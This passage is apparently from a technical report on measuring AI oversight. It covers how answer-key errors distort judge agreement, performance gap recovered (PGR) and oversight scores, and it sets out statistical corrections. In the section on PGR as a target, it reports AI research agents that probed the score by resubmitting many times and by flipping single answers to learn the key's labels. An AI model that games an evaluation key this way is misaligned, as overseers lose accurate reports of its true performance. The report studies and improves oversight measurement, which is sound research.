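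Goel and colleagues measured how similar each model's answers were to the judge's, beyond what their accuracies would predict. All nine judges gave higher marks to more similar models, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for the models' accuracy. The study didn't vary similarity experimentally, so it can't prove that similarity caused the higher marks.

Goel and colleagues also trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved less on tasks where the two models' answers were initially more alike. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Errors in the benchmark keys could exaggerate this trend too, for the reason given above. But if the trend is real, finding a judge whose errors are independent of the overseer's will get harder as both improve.

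### Agreement against the human label

Using a very different kind of model does not guarantee different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models" (Jev and Perplexity's Decider), which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five acted as judges on tasks such as grading essays or chatbot replies against written criteria, with human ratings as the key.

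On all seven datasets that used graded scales, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human ratings. For essays by language learners, the average agreement between Jev and the three language models was 0.38, compared with 0.18 for their agreement with the human ratings, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 errors that each decision model had made most confidently on each dataset. The three language models repeated 96% of Jev's and 86.5% of the Decider's. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be about 50% for Jev and 48% for the Decider, based on how often each language model gave the same wrong grade to other work with the same criterion and human rating. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 95% and 80%. On the essays, however, the language models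 repeated the Decider's errors no more often than expected.

These "errors" are disagreements with human ratings, and some of the ratings are open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on datasets with several raters, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. Several models might also reject the same label because it is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, and that the models may share habits from training, such as a reluctance to give top marks. The data can't separate these explanations. Under any of them, an overseer who relied on one of these models would look more accurate against a key written by another than against the human ratings.

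Skywork-Reward V2, the reward model that stood out in Land and Bikel's audit, shows how shared errors could affect a leaderboard. On benchmarks where a model picks the best of several responses, it agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. On two-option questions, that difference would raise its score by 2*e* × 0.40 over an equally accurate peer, where *e* is the fraction of the key that is wrong. If 5% of the key were wrong, it would score four points higher. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks, but they have not released the data, so others cannot check. On factual multiple-choice questions, reward models showed no unusual agreement with wrong labels.

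Land and Bikel's method may also understate how often models share a key's mistakes. If most strong models make the same mistake as the key, the question looks like an ordinary one that better models get right, and the method misses the error.

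## What key error does to performance gap recovered

A gain of ten points means more when the best achievable result is 15 points above the baseline than when it is 40 points above. To allow for this, researchers often report performance gap recovered (PGR), the gain divided by the gap between the baseline and the best achievable result. Key error usually shrinks both the gain and the gap, so PGR may be accurate even though neither of them is. It may also be less accurate than either.

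### How researchers measure PGR

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced PGR to study whether a weak supervisor can draw out the abilities of a much stronger model. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor, and the experiment produced three scores:

1. The researchers train the small model on a dataset's own labels. Its test accuracy is the weak performance.
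2. The small model labels new examples, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. The student's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. The researchers train another copy of the large model on the dataset's own labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

PGR = (student − weak)/(ceiling − weak).

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the student scores the same as its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), PGR was negative on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same definition. In an oversight experiment, the supervisor, student and ceiling scores could come from unaided overseers, assisted overseers and experts, respectively.

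Burns and colleagues tried three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, which they converted to two-option questions, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when trained with the smallest supervisor. An extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, PGR ranged from near zero to above 40%. In reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, it was usually about 10%. The researchers call the test labels "ground truth" throughout, but in reward modelling each label is only a labeller's preference.

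### Why independent errors cancel

Let *a*ᵥᵥ, *a*ₛ and *a*꜀ be the true accuracies of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. If all three err independently of a two-option key, key error multiplies every difference between their scores by 1 − 2*e*, as it did for protocols, and the factor cancels in the ratio:

(1 − 2*e*)(*a*ₛ − *a*ᵥᵥ) / [(1 − 2*e*)(*a*꜀ − *a*ᵥᵥ)] = (*a*ₛ − *a*ᵥᵥ)/(*a*꜀ − *a*ᵥᵥ).

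For example, true accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% give a PGR of 20/30, or 0.67. With *e* at 0.10, the measured scores are 58%, 74% and 82%, for a PGR of 16/24, which is also 0.67. A large enough experiment would give the right PGR even if no one knew how many labels were wrong, as long as *e* is below one half. With more than two answer options and evenly spread wrong answers, the factor is different but still cancels.

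The result also requires the key to be equally reliable wherever the systems differ. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 2% of the key wrong, and half are hard, with 20% wrong. The supervisor's true accuracy is 70% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, the ceiling model's is 90% and 80%, and the student's is 90% and 55%. The true PGR is 0.50, but the measured PGR is 0.60, because key error shrinks the measured gap most on the hard questions, where the student recovered little of it. Weak supervisors probably give their worst labels on hard questions, so this pattern could be common.

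Without assuming independence, the measured PGR is

[(*a*ₛ − *a*ᵥᵥ) + 2*e*(*s*ₛ − *s*ᵥᵥ)] / [(*a*꜀ − *a*ᵥᵥ) + 2*e*(*s*꜀ − *s*ᵥᵥ)],

where each *s* is the share of the key's errors that the system repeats. If all three systems repeat the same share, the extra terms vanish and PGR is again correct.

### Choosing the ceiling

The cancellation fails if researchers assume a ceiling of 100% instead of measuring one. If the true scores are 60%, 80% and 100%, PGR is 0.50. With *e* at 0.10 and independent errors, the first two scores become 58% and 74%. Against an assumed ceiling of 100%, PGR is 16/42, or 0.38. A perfect system would score 90% on this key, and using that as the ceiling gives 16/32, the correct 0.50.

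The mistake lowers PGR more when the baseline is high. If the weak system scored 90% against the same key, assuming 100% would cut PGR by more than half.

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues shows how much the choice of ceiling can change PGR. On QuALITY, people scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model. That is a PGR of 0.55 against a ceiling of 100%, 0.59 against the 96.7% estimated earlier for a perfect overseer, and 0.63 against the 93.5% that fresh annotators scored. The 0.59 measures how close people came to perfection, and the 0.63 measures how close they came to expert performance.

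A measured ceiling may not be the real limit either. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Compared with the untrained student, the supervisor was on average 4.1 points more accurate, the trained student 7.4 points and the ceiling model 11.2 points, which gives a PGR of 0.46. But the supervisor was sometimes right where the ceiling model was wrong. Counting every question that either of them got right raises the ceiling to 14.1 points and lowers PGR to 0.33.

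Key error could account for part of that 2.9-point rise. When the ceiling model is right but the supervisor and the key are both wrong, the supervisor appears to be right and the ceiling model wrong. If 5% of the labels were wrong and errors were independent, about 0.5 of the 2.9 points would come from such questions. A student that copied its supervisor's mistakes on those questions would appear to have learned from the supervisor.

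### When the systems share the key's errors

In Burns and colleagues' design, the ceiling model trains on labels from the same dataset as the test key, so it can learn the key's recurring errors. The student trains only on the weak supervisor's labels. The table shows what could happen when *e* is 0.10 and the true accuracies of the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model are 60%, 80% and 90%, which give a true PGR of 0.67.

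| Who repeats the key's errors | Share repeated (weak, student, ceiling) | Measured scores | PGR |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Nobody more than chance | 40%, 20%, 10% | 58%, 74%, 82% | 0.67 |
| Ceiling model | 40%, 20%, 60% | 58%, 74%, 92% | 0.47 |
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 60%, 20%, 60% | 62%, 74%, 92% | 0.40 |
| All three equally | 60%, 60%, 60% | 62%, 82%, 92% | 0.67 |
| Supervisor only | 60%, 20%, 10% | 62%, 74%, 82% | 0.60 |
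| Supervisor and student | 60%, 40%, 10% | 62%, 78%, 82% | 0.80 |

In the second row, the ceiling model gets undeserved credit for 60 of every 100 key errors. This makes the gap look wider than it is, so the student seems to have closed less of it than it has.

Whether a model learns a key's errors depends on how predictable they are. Burns and colleagues tested this by training students on artificial labels. When labels were flipped at random, the students became much more accurate than their training labels. When the errors followed a pattern that the students could easily represent, the students copied them and improved little. A ceiling model should therefore ignore random errors in its training labels but may learn a consistent mistake by the annotators.

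Reward modelling seems especially vulnerable to key error. For example, a ceiling model trained directly on people's preferences could learn that they favour longer replies, while the student would learn this only from a weaker model's imitation of those preferences. Burns and colleagues leave open why PGR was so low on this task. Such a bias might explain part of it, if longer replies are not better. Random disagreement among labellers would not explain it, because it cancels out.

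The ratio is more sensitive to these errors when the gap is narrow. Burns and colleagues also used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise two stronger networks on ImageNet. AlexNet scored 56.6%. One network scored 60.7% under AlexNet's supervision and had a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other scored 64.2% and had a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. About 11% of ImageNet's labels are wrong, according to the relabelling described earlier. If each ceiling model repeated a fifth of the wrong labels and the other systems repeated none, each ceiling would be 2.2 points too high. Correcting for this would raise the first PGR to 0.84 and the second only to 0.47. The real bias is probably smaller, because AlexNet learned from ImageNet labels too.

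The last row of the table shows the opposite bias, a PGR that is too high. Suppose a surface cue misleads both the annotators and the weak supervisor, but not the ceiling model. The supervisor repeats 60% of the key's errors instead of the 40% expected by chance. PGR is slightly too low if the student imitates none of this excess, and rises to 0.80 if it imitates all of it. In general, when the ceiling model's errors are independent of the key's, PGR is too high if the student imitates more than a fraction 1 − PGR of the supervisor's excess, which is a third here.

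Burns and colleagues found that students often agreed with the supervisor on more test questions than the supervisor got right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, and so did students trained with the confidence term. If the copied mistakes matched the key's, plain training would get more undeserved credit than training with the confidence term, and the measured advantage of the confidence term would be too small. Complete imitation can't inflate PGR, because a student that gives the same answers as its supervisor has a PGR of 0 on any key. When the researchers added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, average PGR under plain training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

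### When the gap is too small

Even when key error cancels out of the ratio, it makes the ratio noisier, because the denominator shrinks while the sampling error stays about the same.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports a case in which a small denominator made PGR extreme. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, one supervisor scored 11.6%, its student 9.2% and the ceiling model 12.6%. The student scored only 2.4 points below its supervisor, but PGR was −2.43 because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was 1 point. On two other datasets, the same supervisor beat the ceiling model, and Guo and Yang marked PGR as invalid. When the true gap is small, key error can by chance make a supervisor appear to beat the ceiling model.

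A confidence interval for PGR has to account for noise in both the numerator and the denominator. Fieller's method is one standard way to do this. It tests, for each possible value *R*, whether the student's gain differs significantly from *R* times the available gap. The interval contains every *R* for which the difference is not significant.

Suppose the true accuracies are 80%, 83% and 86%, so PGR is 0.50, and each pair of systems gives different answers on 20% of 1,000 two-option questions. With a perfect key, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.95. With *e* at 0.10 and independent errors, it runs from −0.11 to 1.11. With the same flawed key and only 300 questions, the gap is not significantly different from zero, and the data can't rule out any value of PGR.

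Researchers can also use the bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement, recalculates all three scores on that same draw, and repeats this thousands of times. Some draws may have a gap near zero and give very large ratios. These show that the data barely determine PGR, so discarding them would make the interval misleadingly narrow. Neither method corrects for shared errors.

Averaging PGR over tasks lets the task with the smallest gap dominate. Guo and Yang tested plain weak-to-strong training on GSM8K with four pairs of models and got PGRs of 0.24, 0.01, 0.19 and −2.43, which average −0.50. Averaging the accuracies first and then computing one PGR gives about −0.04. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) recommends averaging first because individual PGRs can be arbitrarily large when the floor and the ceiling are close. However, this method gives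 more weight to tasks with large measured gaps, and so to tasks with cleaner keys. Burns and colleagues reported medians for their language tasks, which limit the influence of extreme values but describe only the typical task.

### PGR as a target

By 2026, researchers were having AI agents optimise PGR directly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model from a weak model's labels. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

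The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and each submission returned a PGR. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept the best scorer. Some changed one answer at a time to learn its label from the change in PGR. Both methods reward agreement with the key, including its mistakes. In the example with true accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90%, if the student repeated 60% of the key's errors instead of 20%, its measured PGR would rise from 0.67 to 1.00 with no change in its true accuracy.

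The agents probably didn't get most of their gain by matching errors in the chat labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where quirks of the chat labels could not have helped. The researchers found no significant improvement when they tried a related method on a production model, but they suspect their simple way of scoring answers was the cause.

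None of the studies cited here measured how errors in the test labels affect PGR. Burns and colleagues altered only training labels. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how noise in the supervisor's training labels reaches the student, but measures the final error against the true function. The distortions described above have therefore only been derived, and their size in real experiments is unknown. Researchers could measure it by having experts correct the test labels and then rescoring the saved predictions of all three systems.

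## Correcting scores when the key's error rates are known

Researchers who know how often the key is wrong can calculate the true score from the measured one. The algebra is short, and medical statisticians had worked it out by the 1960s. It is harder to estimate the error rates accurately enough and to decide whether the overseer's errors are independent of the key's, as most of these corrections require.

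### One error rate for the whole key

For two-option questions and independent errors, measured accuracy is *m* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*). Solving for true accuracy gives

*a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

The overseer in the first worked example scored 77.2% against a key with a 10% error rate, and (0.772 − 0.10)/0.80 gives back the true 84%. With *k* options and evenly spread wrong answers, the same step gives

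*a* = [*m* − *e*/(*k* − 1)] / [1 − *ek*/(*k* − 1)].

If 1.42% of the MMLU answers in the 2022 sandwiching experiment were wrong, correcting for them would raise the score of people who had the model's help from 75.4% to 76.4%, so the correction is hardly worth making.

The formula does harm when the overseer shares the key's mistakes. In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the 90%-accurate protocol A scored 82% and the 86%-accurate protocol B scored 88%. The correction puts A at its true 90% but B at 97.5%. B's false lead grows from 6 points to 7.5 because dividing by 1 − 2*e* enlarges any gap between scores.

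Sometimes the corrected accuracy is impossible, which is a sign that the correction has failed. About 10.5% of RVL-CDIP's labels are wrong, yet the document classifier matched 98.8% of the labels. The formula for *k* options, with *k* = 16, gives it a corrected accuracy of 110%. But protocol B's 97.5% looks reasonable, even though it is wrong by more than 11 points.

### Separate rates for flawed and sound outputs

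A key may miss flaws more often than it invents them, so sensitivity and specificity need a correction that uses both of the key's rates. Suppose there are *N* outputs, of which *D* are truly flawed. The key labels *K* of them as flawed, the overseer flags *F*, and *C* are outputs that both flag. Write Se and Sp for the key's sensitivity and specificity. On average,

*K* = *D* × Se + (*N* − *D*)(1 − Sp), so *K* − *N*(1 − Sp) = *D*(Se + Sp − 1).

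The same reasoning applies to the *F* outputs that the overseer flagged. If *x* of them are truly flawed and errors are independent, then

*C* − *F*(1 − Sp) = *x*(Se + Sp − 1).

The overseer's true sensitivity is *x*/*D*, and dividing one line by the other gives

true sensitivity = [*C* − *F*(1 − Sp)] / [*K* − *N*(1 − Sp)].

The key's own sensitivity has cancelled out. A matching formula for the overseer's specificity uses only the key's sensitivity:

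true specificity = [(*N* − *F*)Se − (*K* − *C*)] / [*N* × Se − *K*].

Gart and Buck published a version of this correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues published the form above in 1981. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) showed that the two are equivalent.

The earlier set has 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed. An overseer with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 80 flawed outputs and 45 sound ones. A key with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 labels 117 outputs as flawed, and on average 73.35 of these are among the overseer's 125. The overseer's measured sensitivity is therefore 73.35/117, or 0.627. Staquet's formula gives (73.35 − 3.75)/(117 − 30), which equals the true sensitivity of 0.80.

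That result depends on knowing the key's specificity very precisely:

| Assumed key specificity | Top of the fraction | Bottom | Estimated sensitivity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 (no correction) | 73.35 | 117 | 0.63 |
| 0.98 | 70.85 | 97 | 0.73 |
| 0.97 (true value) | 69.60 | 87 | 0.80 |
| 0.96 | 68.35 | 77 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | 67.10 | 67 | just over 1 |

Each percentage point of specificity takes ten outputs off the denominator and little more than one off the numerator. Researchers would have to re-check about 1,100 sound outputs from a separate pool to estimate the specificity to within one point either way. Even if they knew it exactly, the number of sound outputs that the key mislabels would typically vary by chance by about five around its average of 27, which alone moves the estimate between about 0.76 and 0.85.

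The overseer's specificity is much easier to correct when flaws are rare. If the researchers assumed that the key's sensitivity was 0.80 when it was really 0.90, the formula would give an overseer specificity of 0.96 instead of 0.95.

Brenner proposed a different correction in 1996. In the version for independent errors, and with the same symbols,

Brenner's sensitivity = [*C* × Se + (*F* − *C*)(1 − Sp)] / [*K* × Se + (*N* − *K*)(1 − Sp)].

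Here it gives 0.51, further from the true 0.80 than the uncorrected 0.627. This happens because the formula treats the key's labels as the truth and then applies the key's errors to them a second time.

### How the medical corrections perform

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues compared the Staquet and Brenner methods in simulations, drawing 200 random samples at each of several sizes between 50 and 1,000 patients. In the main simulations, 30% of patients had the disease. When the two tests' errors were independent, Staquet's method was accurate whether the index test was better than the reference standard, worse or equally good. When the index test was better, which is the case that matters for an overseer more accurate than the key, Staquet's estimates tended to be slightly too high in samples of 200 or fewer. The raw sensitivities and Brenner's were both too low by more than 0.1, and the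 researchers concluded that making no correction was better than using Brenner's.

Staquet's method could give impossible values when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of patients had the disease. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions, because the estimate's denominator was almost zero in some samples.

Every method failed when the two tests tended to err on the same patients. One simulation used an index test with sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, a reference standard with both at 0.9, and enough correlation that the two tests together missed 7% of diseased patients instead of 2%. If 30% of patients had the disease, the raw sensitivity would come out at 0.82 and Staquet's corrected sensitivity at 1.01. The raw figure is close to the true 0.8 because the shared errors happen to offset the reference standard's other errors. Staquet's correction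 adjusts for the reference standard's error rates but not for the shared errors, so it loses that offset.

In one of the study's clinical examples, a cell test for precancerous changes in the anus had a raw sensitivity of 0.65 against biopsy. Staquet's method raised this to 0.89, using biopsy error rates borrowed from a gynaecological study. The published 95% interval for the corrected figure, 0.79 to 0.95, is narrower than the one for the raw figure, which can't be right because the correction adds uncertainty. Allowing for chance variation in both the numerator and the denominator of the corrected figure widens the interval to about ±0.20, even if the borrowed rates are exact.

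In another example, dentists' visual inspection was the reference standard for a laser device that detects early tooth decay. The borrowed rates for visual inspection were about 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity, and the examiner had labelled 92% of the teeth as decayed. At those rates, the examiner should have labelled only about 80% as decayed even if every tooth was. The formula therefore estimated that 120% of the teeth were decayed, and it cut the device's specificity from 0.81 to 0.04. The borrowed rates evidently did not describe this examiner. An oversight researcher runs the same risk by taking *e* from a published audit of a benchmark and then using only the benchmark's hardest questions.

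### The Rogan-Gladen estimator and model judges

Rogan and Gladen asked a slightly different question in 1978: what share of a population has a disease, if a fallible screening test is positive for a share *p*? Their estimator is

true share = (*p* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The simple correction for accuracy is a special case of this estimator, where the condition is "the overseer is right" and a positive test is "the key agrees." With two options and independent errors, sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − *e*, so the estimator reduces to (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*).

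Researchers have returned to the estimator because they now use language models to mark other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes having people label a calibration sample, using it to measure how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and putting both rates into the formula. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60%, which the formula corrects to (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

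The paper's confidence interval covers uncertainty in the judge's rates as well as in the raw score. Leaving aside small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected accuracy *θ* is

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge marked, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the shares of correct and wrong answers that it marks properly, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers in the calibration sample. Increasing *n* shrinks only the first term. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, the intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while for most accuracy levels, intervals around the raw score almost never did.

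The paper reports that about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval shorter than 0.1 with this judge. That figure comes from an extreme case, a raw score of 30%, which implies a true accuracy of zero, so the lower half of the interval is cut off. For a model that is right half the time, an interval that short requires about 640 labels under the variance formula, split equally between correct and wrong answers, even with unlimited judge verdicts. The paper's adaptive method saves some labels by running a small pilot and then sampling more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty.

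Researchers with several hundred human labels could also average them and skip the judge. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the variance formula favours using it only when that accuracy exceeds about 85%, and then only for models of middling accuracy. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another on MMLU-Pro, and only 6 of the 56 pairings would have reduced the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, yet calibrating the judge would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been nearly as accurate.

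*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for certifying that a model's failure rate is below a limit. It uses the term "oracle gap" for how much worse the test does when the judge's error rates are estimated rather than known. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of sound answers, and there are 10,000 judge verdicts and 100 human labels, 25 of them for failures. If the judge's rates were known exactly, the test could certify a model with a corrected failure rate of up to 24.1%. With rates estimated from the 100 labels, that maximum drops to 18.8%. The human labels alone would give a maximum of about 17.9%, so adding the 10,000 verdicts raises it by less than a percentage point.

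### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, uses the same two samples without estimating the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average score on the large sample and subtracts the amount by which the judge's average exceeds the human average on the small one. If the judge accepts 60% of all answers, and on the labelled sample accepts 62% where people accept 51%, the estimate is 60 − (62 − 51) = 49%. PPI++, a refinement, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

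Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight has the smallest variance possible. On Chatbot Arena votes, their 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan-Gladen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibration samples held only about 40 to 50 votes. Averaging those votes without a judge would give an interval roughly 0.25 wide, so the judges seem to have contributed little.

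*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another alternative to plugging in estimated rates, which is to fit the human and judge labels together by constrained maximum likelihood. For two-way verdicts, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary maximum likelihood matches PPI++ in large samples.

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the calibration answers come from an easier or harder set than the test answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If half the calibration answers are correct, it accepts 60% of them, which is 10 points too high. On a test set where 80% are correct, it accepts 78%. PPI subtracts the 10 points and estimates 68%, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 80%. Rogan-Gladen's correction works only if the judge's two acceptance rates are the same on both sets.

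### One calibration set for several models

If a judge's error rates never changed, researchers could measure them once and use them to correct the scores of any number of models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large judging two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

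| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its Youden's *J* (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. With shared calibration, the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by a single value of *J*, and dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives about −33. This correction more than doubled the error, and its interval excluded zero by a wide margin. PPI++ got the direction right but overshot, and its interval also misses the true lead.

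Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a comparison. A comparison can pass these checks and still be misleading. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet shared calibration gave Gemma a significant deficit of 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

Correcting two oversight protocols' scores with one value of *e* has the same weakness. It assumes that both protocols' overseers relate to the key's errors in the same way, but the overseers in protocols A and B above did not.

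### A quality check that never fails anything

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic check that was supposed to fail bad conversations by an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the check's results could not be usefully corrected because it failed none of the 100 conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the underlying judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check's verdicts depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on the notes.

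When *p* = 0, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or less, whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate from a check that flags nothing. That is right for this check, which caught none of the 23 defects, so its measured sensitivity was zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. But the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. If a check reliably caught 20% of defective conversations and never raised a false alarm, no flags in 100 conversations would still mean that probably no more than about 15% were defective.

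When such a check flags any conversations, the estimated defect rate depends heavily on the check's specificity, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. If the check flags 10% of conversations and catches 20% of defective ones, the true defect rate is 50% with a specificity of 1 and 33% with a specificity of 0.95.

### From correcting judges to correcting the key

The work on model judges and an oversight experiment use the same mathematics, but people play a different part in each:

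| | Model judge | Oversight experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers want to score | A model's answers | An overseer's verdicts |
| Fallible marker | The judge | The expert key |
| Trusted standard | Human labels on a sample | Something better than the expert key |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* treats human evaluation as the truth and assumes that people have already settled their disagreements. In an oversight experiment, the human labels themselves need correcting. The paper's formulas, variance terms and warnings about low *J* still apply, but researchers have to create a better standard than the key, for example by giving stronger experts more time, sources and software than the people who wrote the key had. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes one of the methods that work without a trusted standard, but it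 still prefers validation data where researchers can collect it.

Choi and colleagues come closest to the oversight problem in an appendix on fallible human checkers. If people accept a share *s* of correct answers and a share *α* of wrong ones, they will accept

*r* = *sθ* + *α*(1 − *θ*)

of a model's answers, where *θ* is its true accuracy. With *s* at 0.95 and *α* at 0.10, a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 78% of the time. Inverting the equation recovers *θ*, and the variance gains two terms for uncertainty in *s* and *α*, which checking more answers can't reduce.

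Choi and colleagues also show how to recover a judge's true rates from its agreement with fallible human labels, provided the judge's errors are independent of the labels' errors. The correction is Staquet's formula, with the judge as the overseer and the human labels as the key. They note that a single human label per answer, of unknown reliability, generally can't determine the model's accuracy, so someone must adjudicate a sample. They derive the correction but don't test it, and their experiments treat MMLU-Pro's key as exact, although Land and Bikel found mistakes in it.

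### Estimating the key's error rate

The most direct way to estimate *e* is to draw a random sample of questions and have the stronger experts settle them, without telling them which answer is the key's. The uncertainty in this estimate has to enter the final interval. If the sample is separate from the questions used for scoring, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (2*a* − 1)² × Var(*e*)] / (1 − 2*e*)²,

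where Var(*e*) is the variance of the estimated error rate. For the overseer who scored 77.2% on 1,000 questions, the 95% interval is about 3 points either way if *e* is exactly 10%. If the 10% comes from 100 re-adjudicated questions, it is about 6 points either way, and unlimited further questions for the overseer would bring it down only to 5.

Researchers can estimate *e* more precisely from the same number of expert reviews if they divide the questions by whether the overseer agrees with the key. In this example they agree on 772 questions, of which the key gets 16 wrong, and disagree on 228, of which the key gets 84 wrong. Suppose the experts re-adjudicate 150 questions from each group. They would expect to find about 55 key errors among the disagreements and 3 among the agreements. Scaling each count up to the size of its group gives 84 + 16 = 100 errors, or 10%. The interval around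 *e* is about 1.9 points either way, compared with 2.8 for 300 questions drawn without regard to agreement.

The same sample gives the overseer's true accuracy without any assumption of independence. On a two-option question, the overseer is right whenever they disagree with a wrong key, and wrong whenever they agree with one. Therefore

An overseer's true accuracy, *a*, equals its measured agreement with the key, *m*, plus the share of all questions where the overseer and the key disagree and the key is wrong, minus the share where they agree and the key is wrong.

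That is 0.772 + 0.084 − 0.016 = 0.84, with an interval of about ±1.9 points for these 1,000 questions. The calculation is PPI with a stratified sample. If researchers have re-adjudicated questions that the overseer also answered, they have little reason to use (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). That formula is for cases where *e* comes from elsewhere, such as an audit done before the experiment.

Checking only the disagreements would miss the 16 shared errors. In their 2019 review, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reported that this shortcut gives biased results and is usually inadvisable. The experts can, however, check a smaller share of the agreements than of the disagreements. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026), Chew and Williams have two people label a random sample, then send most of the disagreements and a smaller share of the agreements to an adjudicator. Each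 adjudicated item is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an agreement with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. These chances must be known in advance and never zero. The result remains valid even if the two labellers are biased or make the same mistakes. In tests on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments, adding the unadjudicated labels reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using adjudicated labels alone.

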